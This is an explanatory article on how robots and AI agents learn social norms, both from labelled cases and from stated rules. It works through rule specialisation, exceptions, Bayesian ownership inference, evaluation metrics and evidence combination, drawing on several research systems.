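# Learning norms from past cases and from stated rules

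## What does it mean to learn a norm from cases and from a stated rule?

Norm learning is the part of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies how a machine can find out what the people around it forbid, allow or require. The machine can generalise from occasions when somebody stopped it or let it carry on, or somebody can tell it the rule. People mix the two freely. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that reaches for a mug to take it to the sink and hears someone say, "Don't, that's Casey's!"

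The sentence conveys a fact about ownership (the mug is Casey's) and a verdict on one case (the robot should not pick up this mug). It also conveys a general rule, because the speaker gives Casey's ownership as the reason, and that reason applies equally to Casey's plate. Other instructions convey only one of these. "This is my desk" claims ownership, "Don't throw this wallet away" gives a verdict, and "Don't touch dirty things" states a rule.

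Tan and colleagues built a system to learn from all of these and ran it on Baxter, a robot that picked up and threw away objects on a table in their demonstrations. The system keeps a set of general prohibitions, a database of verdicts on particular objects, and an estimate of how likely each person is to own each object. It can work out a general rule from a set of cases (example-based generalisation) or learn a rule from a single statement of it (one-shot instruction), a combination the researchers called dual-mode instruction. In one demonstration, a user stopped Baxter from throwing away a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", and the robot then left the other red objects alone too, because it predicted that the same user owned them. A second user told it to throw away one of the first user's objects, and it refused. The second user then claimed the object as exclusively theirs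 and repeated the order, and Baxter complied. Baxter's response changed because the ownership information had changed while the rule stayed the same, which is a good reason to store the two separately.

Two systems from 2026 focus on learning who owns an object. In *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026), a robot observes people handling objects over a long period and concludes that an object belongs to one person, is shared by several people, or has an unknown owner. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the robot asks through smart glasses whose cup the user is drinking from. Even when a robot knows whose cup it is, it needs a norm to determine what it may do with the cup.

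### Norms, cases and rules

A norm is a standard in a group about which actions the group forbids, allows or requires in which circumstances. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, add that enough people must both follow the standard and demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm in this sense, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, define a norm more strictly for their test of AI agents, as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or not, backed by sanctions that everyone can see. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* rejects the sanctions condition because a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce is still a norm. That seems right as a definition, but a norm without visible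 enforcement leaves a learner much less to learn from.

Norms depend heavily on the setting. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday places, such as a library and a beach, and asked what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. They then took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one place, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A machine therefore needs to learn the setting along with the action, because these norms are mostly unusable without it.

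A case is one action on one object, or in one situation, labeled "forbidden" or "allowed". The robot's encounter with Casey's mug is a forbidding case. If the speaker had said "go ahead", it would have been an allowing case. Tan and colleagues call forbidding cases positive examples and allowing cases negative examples. A stated rule is a general prohibition or permission that a person puts into words.

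To use a rule, the 2019 system needs it in a form it can check against an object. A ban on throwing away other people's belongings looks like this:

`forbid trash if ownedBy any`

The action comes before "if" and the condition after it. The object is implicit, and "any" stands for any person the system knows of. A rule may have several conditions, all of which must hold, and a rule with no conditions forbids the action on everything. A prohibition covers a case if it forbids the action in that case, so this one covers throwing away Casey's mug but not a can that nobody owns. A rule can also partly cover a case. If the system is 75% sure that Alexis owns a wallet, and knows of no other possible owner, the rule applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75, and the robot doesn't throw the wallet away if that value exceeds a threshold the user has set.

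A system's vocabulary is the set of properties and relations it can use to state conditions. Tan and colleagues gave their system `ownedBy`, `isColored`, `inArea` and other relations that robot sensors pick up easily. The vocabulary limits what the system can learn from both cases and stated rules. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "while I'm using it", but a system with no condition for "in use" cannot express that rule, however many cases it sees. At best, it can approximate the rule with another condition, such as whether the object is in the place where the owner tends to use things.

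Everyday rules also have exceptions. A robot might have permission to handle all of Blake's possessions except Blake's favourite pencil. One way to handle this is to treat the permission as a defeasible rule, which holds by default but gives way to an exception or a stronger rule. The permission then stays as it is, and the exception for the pencil overrides it. The 2019 system partly works this way, because it stores verdicts on particular objects in its database and checks them before it acts. It also allows any action that no rule forbids, a default that any prohibition can override. The alternative to a defeasible rule is to rewrite the rule so that its conditions no longer cover the exception.

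### Specialising and subtracting

Rewriting is easiest to follow if one thinks of a rule as the set of situations it covers. The prohibition `forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey`, for example, covers a set of situations we can call R.

Specialising a rule means adding a condition so that it applies to fewer cases. If R is the set of situations the original rule covers and C is the set in which the new condition holds, the specialised rule covers R ∩ C. An added condition can never widen a prohibition, but it can easily exempt more cases than anyone intended. For example, adding "in the office" to a rule against picking up Casey's things gives `forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey and inArea office`. This exempts Casey's mug in the kitchen, but also Casey's umbrella in the hall, although nobody mentioned umbrellas.

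Subtracting a permission from an existing prohibition removes the part that the permission covers. If the prohibition covers the set R and the permission covers the set P, the remaining prohibition covers R \ P, everything in R that is not in P. Suppose someone says, "You may pick up anything red." Subtracting that permission from the original prohibition leaves `forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey and not isColored red`, so Casey's umbrella is still off limits unless it is red.

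A permission with two conditions is more awkward. Suppose the speaker says, "You may pick up anything red in the kitchen." One of Casey's things falls outside this permission if it is not red, and it also falls outside if it is not in the kitchen. Either failure is enough. With A for the red things and B for the things in the kitchen:

R \ (A ∩ B) = (R \ A) ∪ (R \ B)

The right-hand side is an "or", and the conditions inside a single rule combine only with "and". The remainder therefore needs two rules:

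`forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey and not isColored red`

`forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey and not inArea kitchen`

Four of Casey's mugs show the effect.

| Casey's mug | Does the "not red" rule cover it? | Does the "not in the kitchen" rule cover it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, in the kitchen | No | No | Allowed |
| Blue, in the kitchen | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| Red, in the office | No | Yes | Forbidden |
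| Blue, in the office | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |

Combining both exclusions into one rule ("not red and not in the kitchen") would be a mistake, because that rule covers only the blue mug in the office and would release two mugs the speaker never gave permission for.

By the same logic, a permission with three conditions can leave three prohibitions. It leaves fewer if it shares a condition with the original prohibition. For example, if the robot may not pick up Casey's things, "You may pick up Casey's red things" leaves only the prohibition on Casey's things that are not red, because the other would cover things of Casey's that are not Casey's, and there are none. The subtraction step in Tan and colleagues' system therefore returns a list of remaining rules. A rule set can grow with every permission, and a person who reads it later may struggle to recognise the simple prohibition it started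 from.

### How a new rule can stand to past cases

When someone states a new rule, a system with any history already has cases that bear on it. Suppose a robot has four cases about picking things up when it hears a new prohibition. People had stopped it from picking up Casey's laptop and Casey's blue mug, both in the office. They had let it pick up Casey's plate and an unowned cup, both in the kitchen.

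| New prohibition | Past cases it reaches | Relation to the cases |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't pick up Casey's things in the office." | Laptop and mug, both forbidden | Repeats what they already imply |
| "Don't pick up Blake's things." | None | Extends to situations they do not reach |
| "Don't pick up Casey's things." | Laptop and mug, forbidden; plate, allowed | Broader than they allow |
| "Don't pick up anything in the kitchen." | Plate and cup, both allowed | Contradicts them outright |

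If the robot has already generalised from the laptop and the mug to Casey's things in the office, stating that rule changes nothing. A more cautious learner might have recorded only the two objects, and the same rule would extend what it had learned. Whether a rule repeats what a learner already knows therefore depends on how the learner generalised as well as on the cases it saw.

For Blake's things, the robot has only the rule the speaker stated. It has no past cases that support or contradict the rule, so it can't check the rule or tell which exceptions Blake would make.

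The robot can start from the statement "Don't pick up Casey's things." The plate shows that this is too broad if taken literally, and the obvious difference between the plate and the other two objects is the room. Adding "in the office" makes the statement consistent with all the cases. The robot can add this only because its vocabulary has a condition for place. If it could record owners but not rooms, nothing in its records would distinguish the plate from the mug, and the statement would seem to contradict the past cases.

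The kitchen rule can't be repaired this way. It contradicts the past verdict in every case it covers, so narrowing it to fit those verdicts would leave no past case to support it. The household may have changed its mind, the earlier verdicts may have been mistakes, or the speaker may be exaggerating. We can't tell which from the cases alone. All four relations also hold for a new permission with the labels swapped, so a permission is too broad when it covers cases that people forbade.

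### Why neither source is enough alone

The same case can fit many rules. A single case in which touching Casey's mug is forbidden could reflect a ban on touching Casey's things, on touching mugs, or on touching anything near the sink. More cases rule out some of these candidates, but slowly. When Tan and colleagues gave their simulated system verdicts on only a quarter of the objects, the rules it inferred often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones. They attributed this to the number of rules that fit a limited set of examples.

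Much newer systems have a similar problem. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, put a language-model agent into a community of other agents that enforced an unstated norm. In one trial, the norm was to include a particular symbol in every message. The other agents also had a habit of using a second symbol and two odd words, which nobody enforced. The newcomer wrote up the norm as requiring all four. All four did appear in the examples, but the newcomer didn't distinguish the norm from the habits in its write-up.

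Prohibitions are especially hard to learn by watching people because, as *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out, there is usually nothing to see when someone complies.

Statements have the opposite weakness, because they give the general point and leave out conditions that the speaker expects the listener to fill in. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) measured how much this matters for the written rules of r/AskReddit, a large discussion forum. A language model audited the same 37,286 moderation decisions against three versions of the rules. With the rule headings alone, the model classified 18.2% of the decisions as ambiguous, meaning that the rules could also have supported the opposite decision. The figure fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and examples added, and to 7.4% with the full text, including exceptions and worked examples.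 These percentages come from one model and one forum, whose moderators have refined their rules for over a decade, so they may not hold elsewhere. The drop is more convincing than the levels because only the wording of the rules changed between runs, though some of the added wording was examples, which are themselves cases.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) separates explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which they grasp through examples, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Lawyers have long worked with both stated rules and examples. A court's past decision is a precedent, which means it limits how later cases may be decided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that a precedent does so both through its holding, which supplies a rule, and through its facts, which supply an example of that rule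 in use. "Don't, that's Casey's!" also combines a rule with an example. From the words "that's Casey's", the robot can learn that the owner matters and not the mug, which it couldn't have learned from any single case. But it needs another case to learn whether Casey minds about the plate in the kitchen.

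## How does a system work out a norm from labelled cases, and what can go wrong?

A robot told "no" about one mug has to work out what else the "no" applies to. Tan and colleagues started from a standard method called separate-and-conquer rule learning, in which a program writes rules one at a time, adding conditions to each, until the rules cover all the forbidding cases and none of the allowing ones. The method requires all the cases at the start, but a household robot gets them one by one, and it would be hard to live with if it rewrote all its rules after each verdict. Their 2019 system therefore makes a limited change after each case, with separate procedures for forbidding and allowing cases.

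### From a forbidding case to a rule

Suppose people have let a robot pick up an unowned red cup in the office and Blake's blue plate in the kitchen. Then someone stops it from picking up Casey's red mug in the office. The system starts with a rule that has no conditions, `forbid pickUp`, which covers every object, and looks for conditions to add that still leave the mug covered. It does this by beam search. At each step, it keeps only the few candidate rules that wrongly forbid the fewest allowed cases, and extends those.

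| Candidate rule | Allowing cases it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `forbid pickUp` | Cup and plate | 2 |
| `forbid pickUp if isColored red` | Cup | 1 |
| `forbid pickUp if inArea office` | Cup | 1 |
| `forbid pickUp if ownedBy any` | Plate | 1 |
| `forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey` | None | 0 |

The rule about Casey's things has the best (lowest) score here. If that score is below a set threshold, the system adds the rule and deletes any rules that have become redundant. Otherwise, it adds nothing, and the verdict stays in the database but applies only to that mug. This would happen if the mug were off limits because of a crack and the system had no condition for cracks.

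The score counts only mistakes on cases that allow the action, so covering more of the cases that forbid it doesn't improve a rule's score. "Don't pick up red things that someone owns" would also score zero in this example. Starting from the empty rule pushes the system towards short, general rules, but the score does not.

### From an allowing case to an exception

An allowing case matters to the rules only if some rule currently forbids it. Say the robot has the rule `forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey`, based on Casey's mug and laptop in the office, and someone lets it pick up Casey's plate in the kitchen. The system takes each rule that covers the plate and adds conditions to it, this time looking for a narrower rule that still covers the plate but covers as few of the forbidding cases as possible. `forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey and inArea kitchen` covers the plate and neither of the other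 two objects. The system subtracts that from the original rule and is left with:

`forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey and not inArea kitchen`

The robot may now pick up the plate, but it may also pick up Casey's phone from the kitchen counter, which nobody mentioned. Nobody has stopped the robot from touching anything in the kitchen, so the search doesn't narrow the exception. A single case that allows an action can therefore lead the system to allow it throughout a room, just as a single case that forbids an action can lead the system to forbid it there.

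As with forbidding cases, the change has to pass a threshold. If every possible exception would also permit too many objects that people have forbidden, the system keeps the rule unchanged and only records the verdict on the plate.

### Scoring cases when the owner is uncertain

When the system is unsure who owns something, it counts the case as a fraction instead of as simply covered or not covered. The wallet that was probably Alexis's, for example, counts as 0.75. If a person has forbidden throwing that wallet away, the rule against throwing away owned things gets a true positive value of 0.75. If a person has allowed it, the rule gets a false positive value of 0.75, because it forbids an allowed action to that degree. The system adds up these values over all the cases, so four allowed objects at 0.25 each count against a rule as much as one certain mistake.

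(Tan and colleagues give the forbidden object a false positive value of 0.25 as well. By their own definition a false positive is an allowed case that a rule forbids, so the missing quarter should be a false negative.)

Uncertain ownership also creates a dilemma. The robot knows that it may not throw away owned things, and it tries to throw away a can that is probably nobody's. Someone stops it. Either somebody owns the can after all, or there is another rule that the robot hasn't learned. The 2019 system decides by counting. If more than 10% of the verdicts people have given conflict with its current rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its estimate of who owns the can, using Bayes' rule:

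P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Let's say Alexis is the only possible owner and the robot puts the chance that the can is hers at 20%. If the robot's only rule about throwing things away is a ban on throwing away owned things, P(forbidden | owned) is 1 and P(forbidden) is 0.2. A single "no" then raises the estimate to 1 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so the robot becomes certain that the can belongs to Alexis. If the can is red and the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, P(forbidden) is 1 whether or not she owns it, and the estimate stays at 20%.

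The first of these results is a problem if the real reason was something else, such as the can still being full. The robot would then have a false belief about Alexis and no rule about full cans. The 10% cut-off makes this more likely as verdicts accumulate, because one conflict is enough to trigger a search for new rules with nine verdicts, but it takes six with fifty. Tan and colleagues chose the cut-off as a rule of thumb because they had no principled way to assign each possible rule a probability in advance. They limited the damage by not using owners inferred this way as evidence in later searches for rules.

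### Four blocks, many rules

Tan and colleagues filmed a Baxter robot learning a norm from four cases. The robot knew from the start who owned each block. A person forbade it to pick up one of Xuan's blocks, then two more owned blocks, and then allowed it to pick up a block that nobody owned. Baxter learned from these cases not to pick up owned objects, and it refused when asked to pick up another of Xuan's blocks.

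The two procedures can reach this rule as follows. When the first "no" arrives, there are no allowing cases, so every rule that covers the block scores zero, including the empty rule, which forbids picking up anything. If the system keeps the empty rule, the next two forbidding cases already fit it. The unowned block is then an exception, and the system looks for a narrower rule that covers it and none of the three forbidden blocks. "Not owned by anyone" works, and subtracting it leaves `forbid pickUp if ownedBy any`.

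But other rules would fit too. Suppose that the three forbidden blocks were all red and on the left of the table, that they belonged to two different people, and that the allowed block was blue and on the right. (These details are made up.) The rules below all agree with the four verdicts but disagree about two new blocks.

| Rule that fits all four cases | Xuan's blue block, on the right | An unowned red block, on the left |
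|---|---|---|
| Don't pick up owned things | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Don't pick up red things | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Don't pick up things on the left | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Don't pick up things that are owned and red | Allowed | Allowed |
| Don't pick up things that are owned, or red, or both | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Don't pick up those three blocks | Allowed | Allowed |

To narrow down the general rules in the table, the system needs a labelled case where they lead to different verdicts, such as the unowned red block. A hundred red, owned blocks on the left would fit all of the rules. A person teaching a robot should therefore vary one thing at a time.

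The robot could also ask a person. *Few-Shot Induction of Generalized Logical Concepts via Human Guidance* (2020) addresses the same difficulty, that one or a few examples match so many rules that counting the examples each rule covers can't decide between them. Its system learns concepts such as an L-shaped structure of blocks from a single instance, and asks a person which of two possible conditions is more useful. For the L, it might ask whether the upright part has to be exactly one block shorter than the whole structure, or merely shorter. One answer can settle a question that many similar examples would leave open, but only if the right condition is among the options.

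### How well the learned rules did

Tan and colleagues tested the two procedures in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and nobody owned the other five. The researchers generated verdicts from three rules, which banned throwing away anything that had an owner, picking up the second agent's blocks, and collecting red blocks. They then checked whether the system could recover the rules.

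They gave the system verdicts on all the blocks, half of them or a quarter of them. (The text says 75% for the middle condition, but the table says 0.50, and a later passage about "at least 50%" of the verdicts suggests that the table is right.) The system either knew the owners for certain or knew them with only 40% to 80% certainty. These are the averages over 100 trials:

| Share of blocks with verdicts | Owners known: accuracy / F1 | Owners uncertain: accuracy / F1 |
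|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.889 / 0.840 |
| Half | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.842 / 0.724 |
| A quarter | 0.787 / 0.523 | 0.761 / 0.519 |
| Baseline: allow everything | 0.583 / 0.000 | 0.583 / 0.000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that the learned rules get right. It isn't enough on its own, because a baseline robot that allows everything scores 58.3% without learning anything. Of the 20 blocks, that robot is right about 5 for throwing away, 15 for picking up and, on average, 15 for collecting, since a quarter of the blocks are red.

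F1 measures how well the rules pick out the forbidden actions. It combines precision, the share of the actions the rules forbid that really are forbidden, with recall, the share of the really forbidden actions that the rules forbid:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 5 of 20 blocks are off limits, and a rule marks three blocks as off limits, two of them correctly. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/5, which gives an F1 of 0.5. Its accuracy is still 0.8, because it classifies 16 of the 20 blocks correctly. The result for a quarter of the blocks is similar, with an accuracy of 0.787 and an F1 of 0.523, so accuracy alone makes that system seem much better than it was.

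F1 can mislead too, because it leaves out the cases a system correctly allows. A robot that forbade everything would have an F1 of about 0.55 in this simulation, slightly higher than the system that learned from a quarter of the blocks. Its accuracy would be only about 0.42, so F1 and accuracy need to be read together.

Uncertainty about owners did the most harm when cases were plentiful. Accuracy fell by about 11 points when the system had verdicts on every block, but by fewer than 3 points when it had verdicts on only a quarter of them, because the shortage of cases was already the main problem. The accuracy of 0.995 doesn't show how well the system judges new blocks, since it already had verdicts on all 20.

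A second test was closer to how people would use such a robot. The system had to collect all 20 blocks, or throw them all away, except where the hidden rules forbade it. The researchers corrected it whenever it wrongly acted or wrongly held back, and told it the true owner where ownership mattered. In the collecting task, it made 6.30 mistakes on average, while a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75. In the throwing-away task, it made 6.32 on average, while that same robot would have made 15.

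These are real improvements, and the system made them with no stated rules and only 20 blocks to learn from. But the baseline makes the second result look better than it is. Only the five unowned blocks could go in the bin, so a robot that refused to throw anything away would have made just five mistakes, though it would have been useless for clearing a table. A robot that refused to collect anything would have made about 11 mistakes in the collecting task.

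In this test, whenever nobody corrected the system, it recorded its own prediction as a new case. That was safe because the researchers corrected every mistake. In a real house, people may say nothing because they are in another room, and the robot would then store its own errors as evidence.

### Learning from what people do

Often a learner gets no verdicts and can only watch others act. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, studied this in a simulated orchard, where agents ate apples that grew back more slowly as a nearby river got dirtier. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms. One norm forbade taking apples from another agent's land, and another required the agent in the cleaner role to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer spent 300 steps alongside them. It started with a list of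 68 candidate norms and gave each a 5% probability.

The newcomer assumed that the others knew the norms and mostly complied. For each candidate norm, it worked out how the others would probably act if the norm were in force, and compared this with what they did. An agent that walks past a neighbour's apples is giving up an easy reward, which makes more sense if a norm forbids taking them. The newcomer treated a norm as real once its probability reached 95%. Raising the probability from 5% to 95% takes evidence that is 361 times as likely with the norm as without it. Nine independent observations are enough if each is twice as likely with the norm. That explains how the newcomer could learn most of the norms within 300 steps, where earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions.

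It also learned many norms that didn't exist, and as it observed for longer, it picked these up faster than real ones. With all five norms in force, its recall rose from 0.25 after 75 steps to 0.83 after 300, while its precision fell from 0.47 to 0.32. Those final figures mean that it had learned roughly 13 norms, about nine of them false. With only one norm in force, its final precision was 0.06.

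Some of the false norms were near-copies of real ones. The list had separate entries for cleaning the river at 30% dirt, 35%, 40% and so on, and anyone who must clean it at 30% must also clean it at 40%. The newcomer updated each candidate separately to keep the calculation manageable, so evidence already explained by one norm still counted in favour of the others. These errors are mostly harmless, because a cleaner who believes both entries does the same work as one who believes only the 30% entry. The precision score therefore understates how well the newcomer behaved.

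Oldenburg and Tan describe a more worrying error, which they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The newcomer sometimes inferred a norm that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. No such norm existed, but the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. Wynn and colleagues' language-model newcomer made a related mistake when it wrote its neighbours' habits into the norm.

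The newcomer also made the reverse mistake of doubting a norm that did exist. This norm required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do it and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer gave the norm an average probability of only 0.4, because it couldn't distinguish a norm that people try and fail to keep from one that doesn't exist.

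False norms can even become real. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no experienced agents and no norms at all. The learners watched each other, tried out norms they thought might hold, and converged on shared ones. Many served no purpose. A ban on moving while facing east emerged in what appears to be 6 of the 13 runs. (The table lists it as "0.46%", which with 13 runs only makes sense as a proportion.)

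Labelled cases have a clear advantage over behaviour alone, which rarely shows that an action is allowed if nobody happens to do it. If someone had moved while the river was filthy and another agent had said "that's fine", that label would have ruled out the accidental prohibition.

### What to assume about everything else

No matter how many cases a system has, it will meet situations that none of them cover, so it needs a default. The 2019 system treats anything that no rule forbids as allowed. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its learner watches agents who follow the norms and treats any action it hasn't seen in a given situation as forbidden, unless it gets an instruction or evidence to the contrary. It treats an action it has seen as obligatory if that was the only one it saw in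 the situation, and as permitted if it saw several.

One test of this used a simulated supermarket, where the cautious learner had to walk to the shopping baskets. The shop was a grid of 437 squares, and the learner might have to act in 349 of them. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had a single obligatory action for 278 of those squares, or 80%. It had to choose for itself in only a few places, and it completed the task nearly every time from the start of training. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, took about 1,500 attempts to do well. On the full shopping trip, an ordinary learner sometimes broke norms more than 50 times in one early attempt, for example by bumping into shelves. The cautious learner broke none, because it only did what a norm-following agent had done in the same place, and actions in this simulation always have their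 intended effect.

The comparison of speed leaves out the 2,500 attempts that a reinforcement learner had already spent learning the route, with penalties for breaking norms, before it produced the demonstrations. The cautious learner was quick because it could learn from those demonstrations instead of making the same mistakes itself.

The learner also didn't learn many norms in the ordinary sense. Turning left at the fish counter is the quickest way to the baskets, but shoppers aren't obliged to do it, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may only be the best one. The same thing happened when they compared two full shopping trips to extract more general obligations. The resulting obligations were to get a basket, put something in it, pay and go to the exit. Paying matches the simulator's norm against shoplifting, but none of the norms the simulator monitors requires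 a shopper to take a basket or buy anything.

This is also over-generalisation, but it makes the learned norm too restrictive. It does little harm while the learner stays in places where it has observed people. If something pushes it elsewhere, it treats every action there as forbidden, including those that would get it out. In a shop with a different layout, this would happen almost everywhere.

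Whether people assume that an unmentioned act is allowed depends on whether the rules they have read are permissions or prohibitions. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a book of exactly two rules for its mice. Half read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, which neither rule mentioned, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 among those who read the permissions and 5.74 among those who read the prohibitions.

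This is probably because people think about why the teacher chose those rules. A teacher would have little reason to list the barns that mice may visit if they may visit all of them. The 2019 system can't reason this way. If it sees only cases where something is allowed, it has no prohibition to make an exception to, so it learns nothing general and continues to treat everything as allowed. The supermarket learner's default is closer to what people do with a list of permissions, but it learns from demonstrations, and a shopper who walks down one aisle isn't telling anyone that the others are closed.

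In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume that everything else was allowed, but this tendency weakened when the action was potentially harmful. That suggests giving a robot a separate default for each action instead of one default for all of them. If the default is "allowed", people can correct the robot only after it has done something wrong, which is tolerable if it picked up the wrong mug but not if it threw away a photograph. A default of "forbidden" protects the photograph, but somebody has to give permission to throw away every empty can until the robot has learned which things are rubbish.

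## How does a system take a norm from a single statement, and what can go wrong?

A person can spare a robot much of this guesswork by stating the rule. The robot then has to recognise that it has heard a rule, work out which action and objects it covers, and store it in a form it can check later. If the robot gets any of this wrong, there may be no other evidence to reveal the mistake.

### What Baxter took from four words

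"No Baxter, that's mine!" names no action, no object and no owner, so Baxter had to fill the gaps from the situation. It was throwing something away, so "no" had to be about throwing away. "That" was the object it was handling, and "mine" referred to the speaker, Xuan. Tan and colleagues' system recorded three things:

| Type of record | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict on one object | Don't throw this object away |
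| Ownership claim | Xuan owns this object |
| Rule | `forbid trash if ownedBy Xuan` |

The rule covers only Xuan's things. Tan and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which assume that speakers are as specific as they need to be. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" almost never means "Don't touch people's stuff!"

This choice let Baxter obey the second user who later claimed the object. Under the rule `forbid trash if ownedBy any`, Baxter would have had to refuse anyone who wanted to throw away their own rubbish. But a robot that has learned only about Xuan's things may still throw away Casey's photograph. It needs more cases or another statement to learn the wider rule.

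This was one filmed demonstration. Tan and colleagues do not report how often their system turns a sentence into the right rule, and they focus on what the system does after interpreting the sentence.

### From a sentence to a frame

Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe those earlier steps in more detail. Their system reads simple English sentences and stores each norm as a frame, which is a record with four slots. Two sentences about eating on the bus would fill the slots like this:

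| Slot | "Do not eat on the bus." | "People rarely eat on the bus." |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Eating | Eating |
| Context | Bus | Bus |
| Evaluation | Impermissible | Empty |
| Prevalence | Empty | Rarely |

A parser first translates the sentence into logical statements and lists the possible meanings of ambiguous words. The system then looks for a pattern that marks a norm, such as a word like "should" or "often" together with an action and perhaps a place. In "You can run in the park", "run" could describe flowing water, but the system drops that meaning because the pattern requires something a person does. Finally, the system creates a frame, or adds the sentence as evidence to an existing frame with the same behaviour and context.

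The separate slots for evaluation and prevalence distinguish what people should do from what they actually do. For example, cheating is common, but few people would call it permissible.

The system fills the evaluation slot using a short list of words. "Should", "must" and "ought to" mean obligatory, "can" and "may" mean optional, and "should not", "cannot" and "do not" mean impermissible. It also treats a bare command such as "Sit in church" as an obligation. This works for church but not for "Pass the salt", where the speaker wants the salt only once. Olson and Forbus point out that "must" is also ambiguous, because it can describe what a goal requires. For example, "You must press the red button to start the machine" doesn't oblige anyone to start the machine.

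The researchers tested the system on 100 sentences that introduce a norm and 135 that don't. Some of the 135 were deliberately similar to norms, such as "Karli yelled in the library", which has the same action and place as "You should not yell in the library". The system recognised all 100 norms and wrongly found a norm in four of the other sentences, for an F1 of 0.98. But the researchers had written or simplified the sentences themselves and made sure they included every wording pattern. The result shows that the rules work on the kind of sentence they were built for. People talking in a kitchen would soon use other kinds.

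### Combining several teachers

People often disagree about a norm, so the system needs a way to combine their statements. Olson and Forbus use Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that lets a source leave part of its support uncommitted. Uncommitted support represents not knowing the answer, which differs from thinking both answers are equally likely.

Suppose teacher A gives 0.8 support to "required" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while teacher B gives 0.6 to "not required" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The first step is to multiply each part of A's support by each part of B's:

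| | B: not required (0.6) | B: uncommitted (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A: required (0.8) | Conflict: 0.48 | Required: 0.32 |
| A: uncommitted (0.2) | Not required: 0.12 | Uncommitted: 0.08 |

Dempster's rule then discards the conflict and divides each remaining value by their total, 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. "Required" gets 0.32 / 0.52, or about 0.62, "not required" gets 0.23, and 0.15 stays uncommitted. The belief in "required" is therefore 0.62. Its plausibility is 0.77, which includes the uncommitted 0.15 because that part could still turn out to support "required".

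These numbers no longer show that nearly half the original weight was in conflict. A single undecided teacher could have given the same three numbers without any conflict. The robot should treat the two cases differently. It could ask an undecided teacher for more detail, but if two teachers disagree, it needs to find out whether they had different circumstances in mind, or which of them gets to decide. It should therefore keep the conflicting weight, 0.48, alongside the result.

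In extreme cases, the combined answer can be one that both teachers thought unlikely. If one teacher gives 0.9 to "required" and 0.1 to "optional", and the other gives 0.9 to "forbidden" and 0.1 to "optional", normalising puts all the weight on "optional". Olson and Forbus's system can't produce this result because it gives every statement 0.9 support and leaves 0.1 uncommitted.

Olson and Forbus's example shows how much disagreement the method can hide. A bus driver says you may eat on the bus, two friends say you shouldn't, a stranger says you should, and a sign says you can. "Optional" and "impermissible" each end up with a belief of about 0.47 and a plausibility of about 0.48. Combining the five statements discards 99.8% of the total weight as conflict, so the system has established only that people are split. Yet the narrow gap between belief and plausibility makes the system look well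 informed, and they describe it as growing more confident with each statement.

The method also turns narrow majorities into strong beliefs. The system accepts a norm when the midpoint between belief and plausibility reaches 0.9. If ten people say that something is required and nine say that it is forbidden, the nine opposing pairs roughly cancel, and the midpoint for "required" is about 0.91. This makes sense if there is one right answer and each person is an independent, equally reliable witness to it, but an office where nine people out of nineteen object doesn't have a settled norm.

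In a second test, the system answered all 94 questions about the norms it had learned, half about what people should do and half about what they do. The questions covered the same sentences it had learned from, so the test mainly checked whether it had stored and combined them correctly.

### Words the system can't match

The system links every behaviour and place to a concept in a large knowledge base. If it can't find a place in the sentence, it sets the norm's context to the most general location it has, so the norm applies everywhere.

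That is reasonable for "You should not steal", but risky when the sentence has a condition that isn't a place. "Don't run when the floor is wet" would become a ban on running, which is only a nuisance, but "You may use the stove when I'm home" would become permission to use the stove at any time. A safer system would not store a permission if it couldn't match one of the conditions, and would show the speaker which words it couldn't match.

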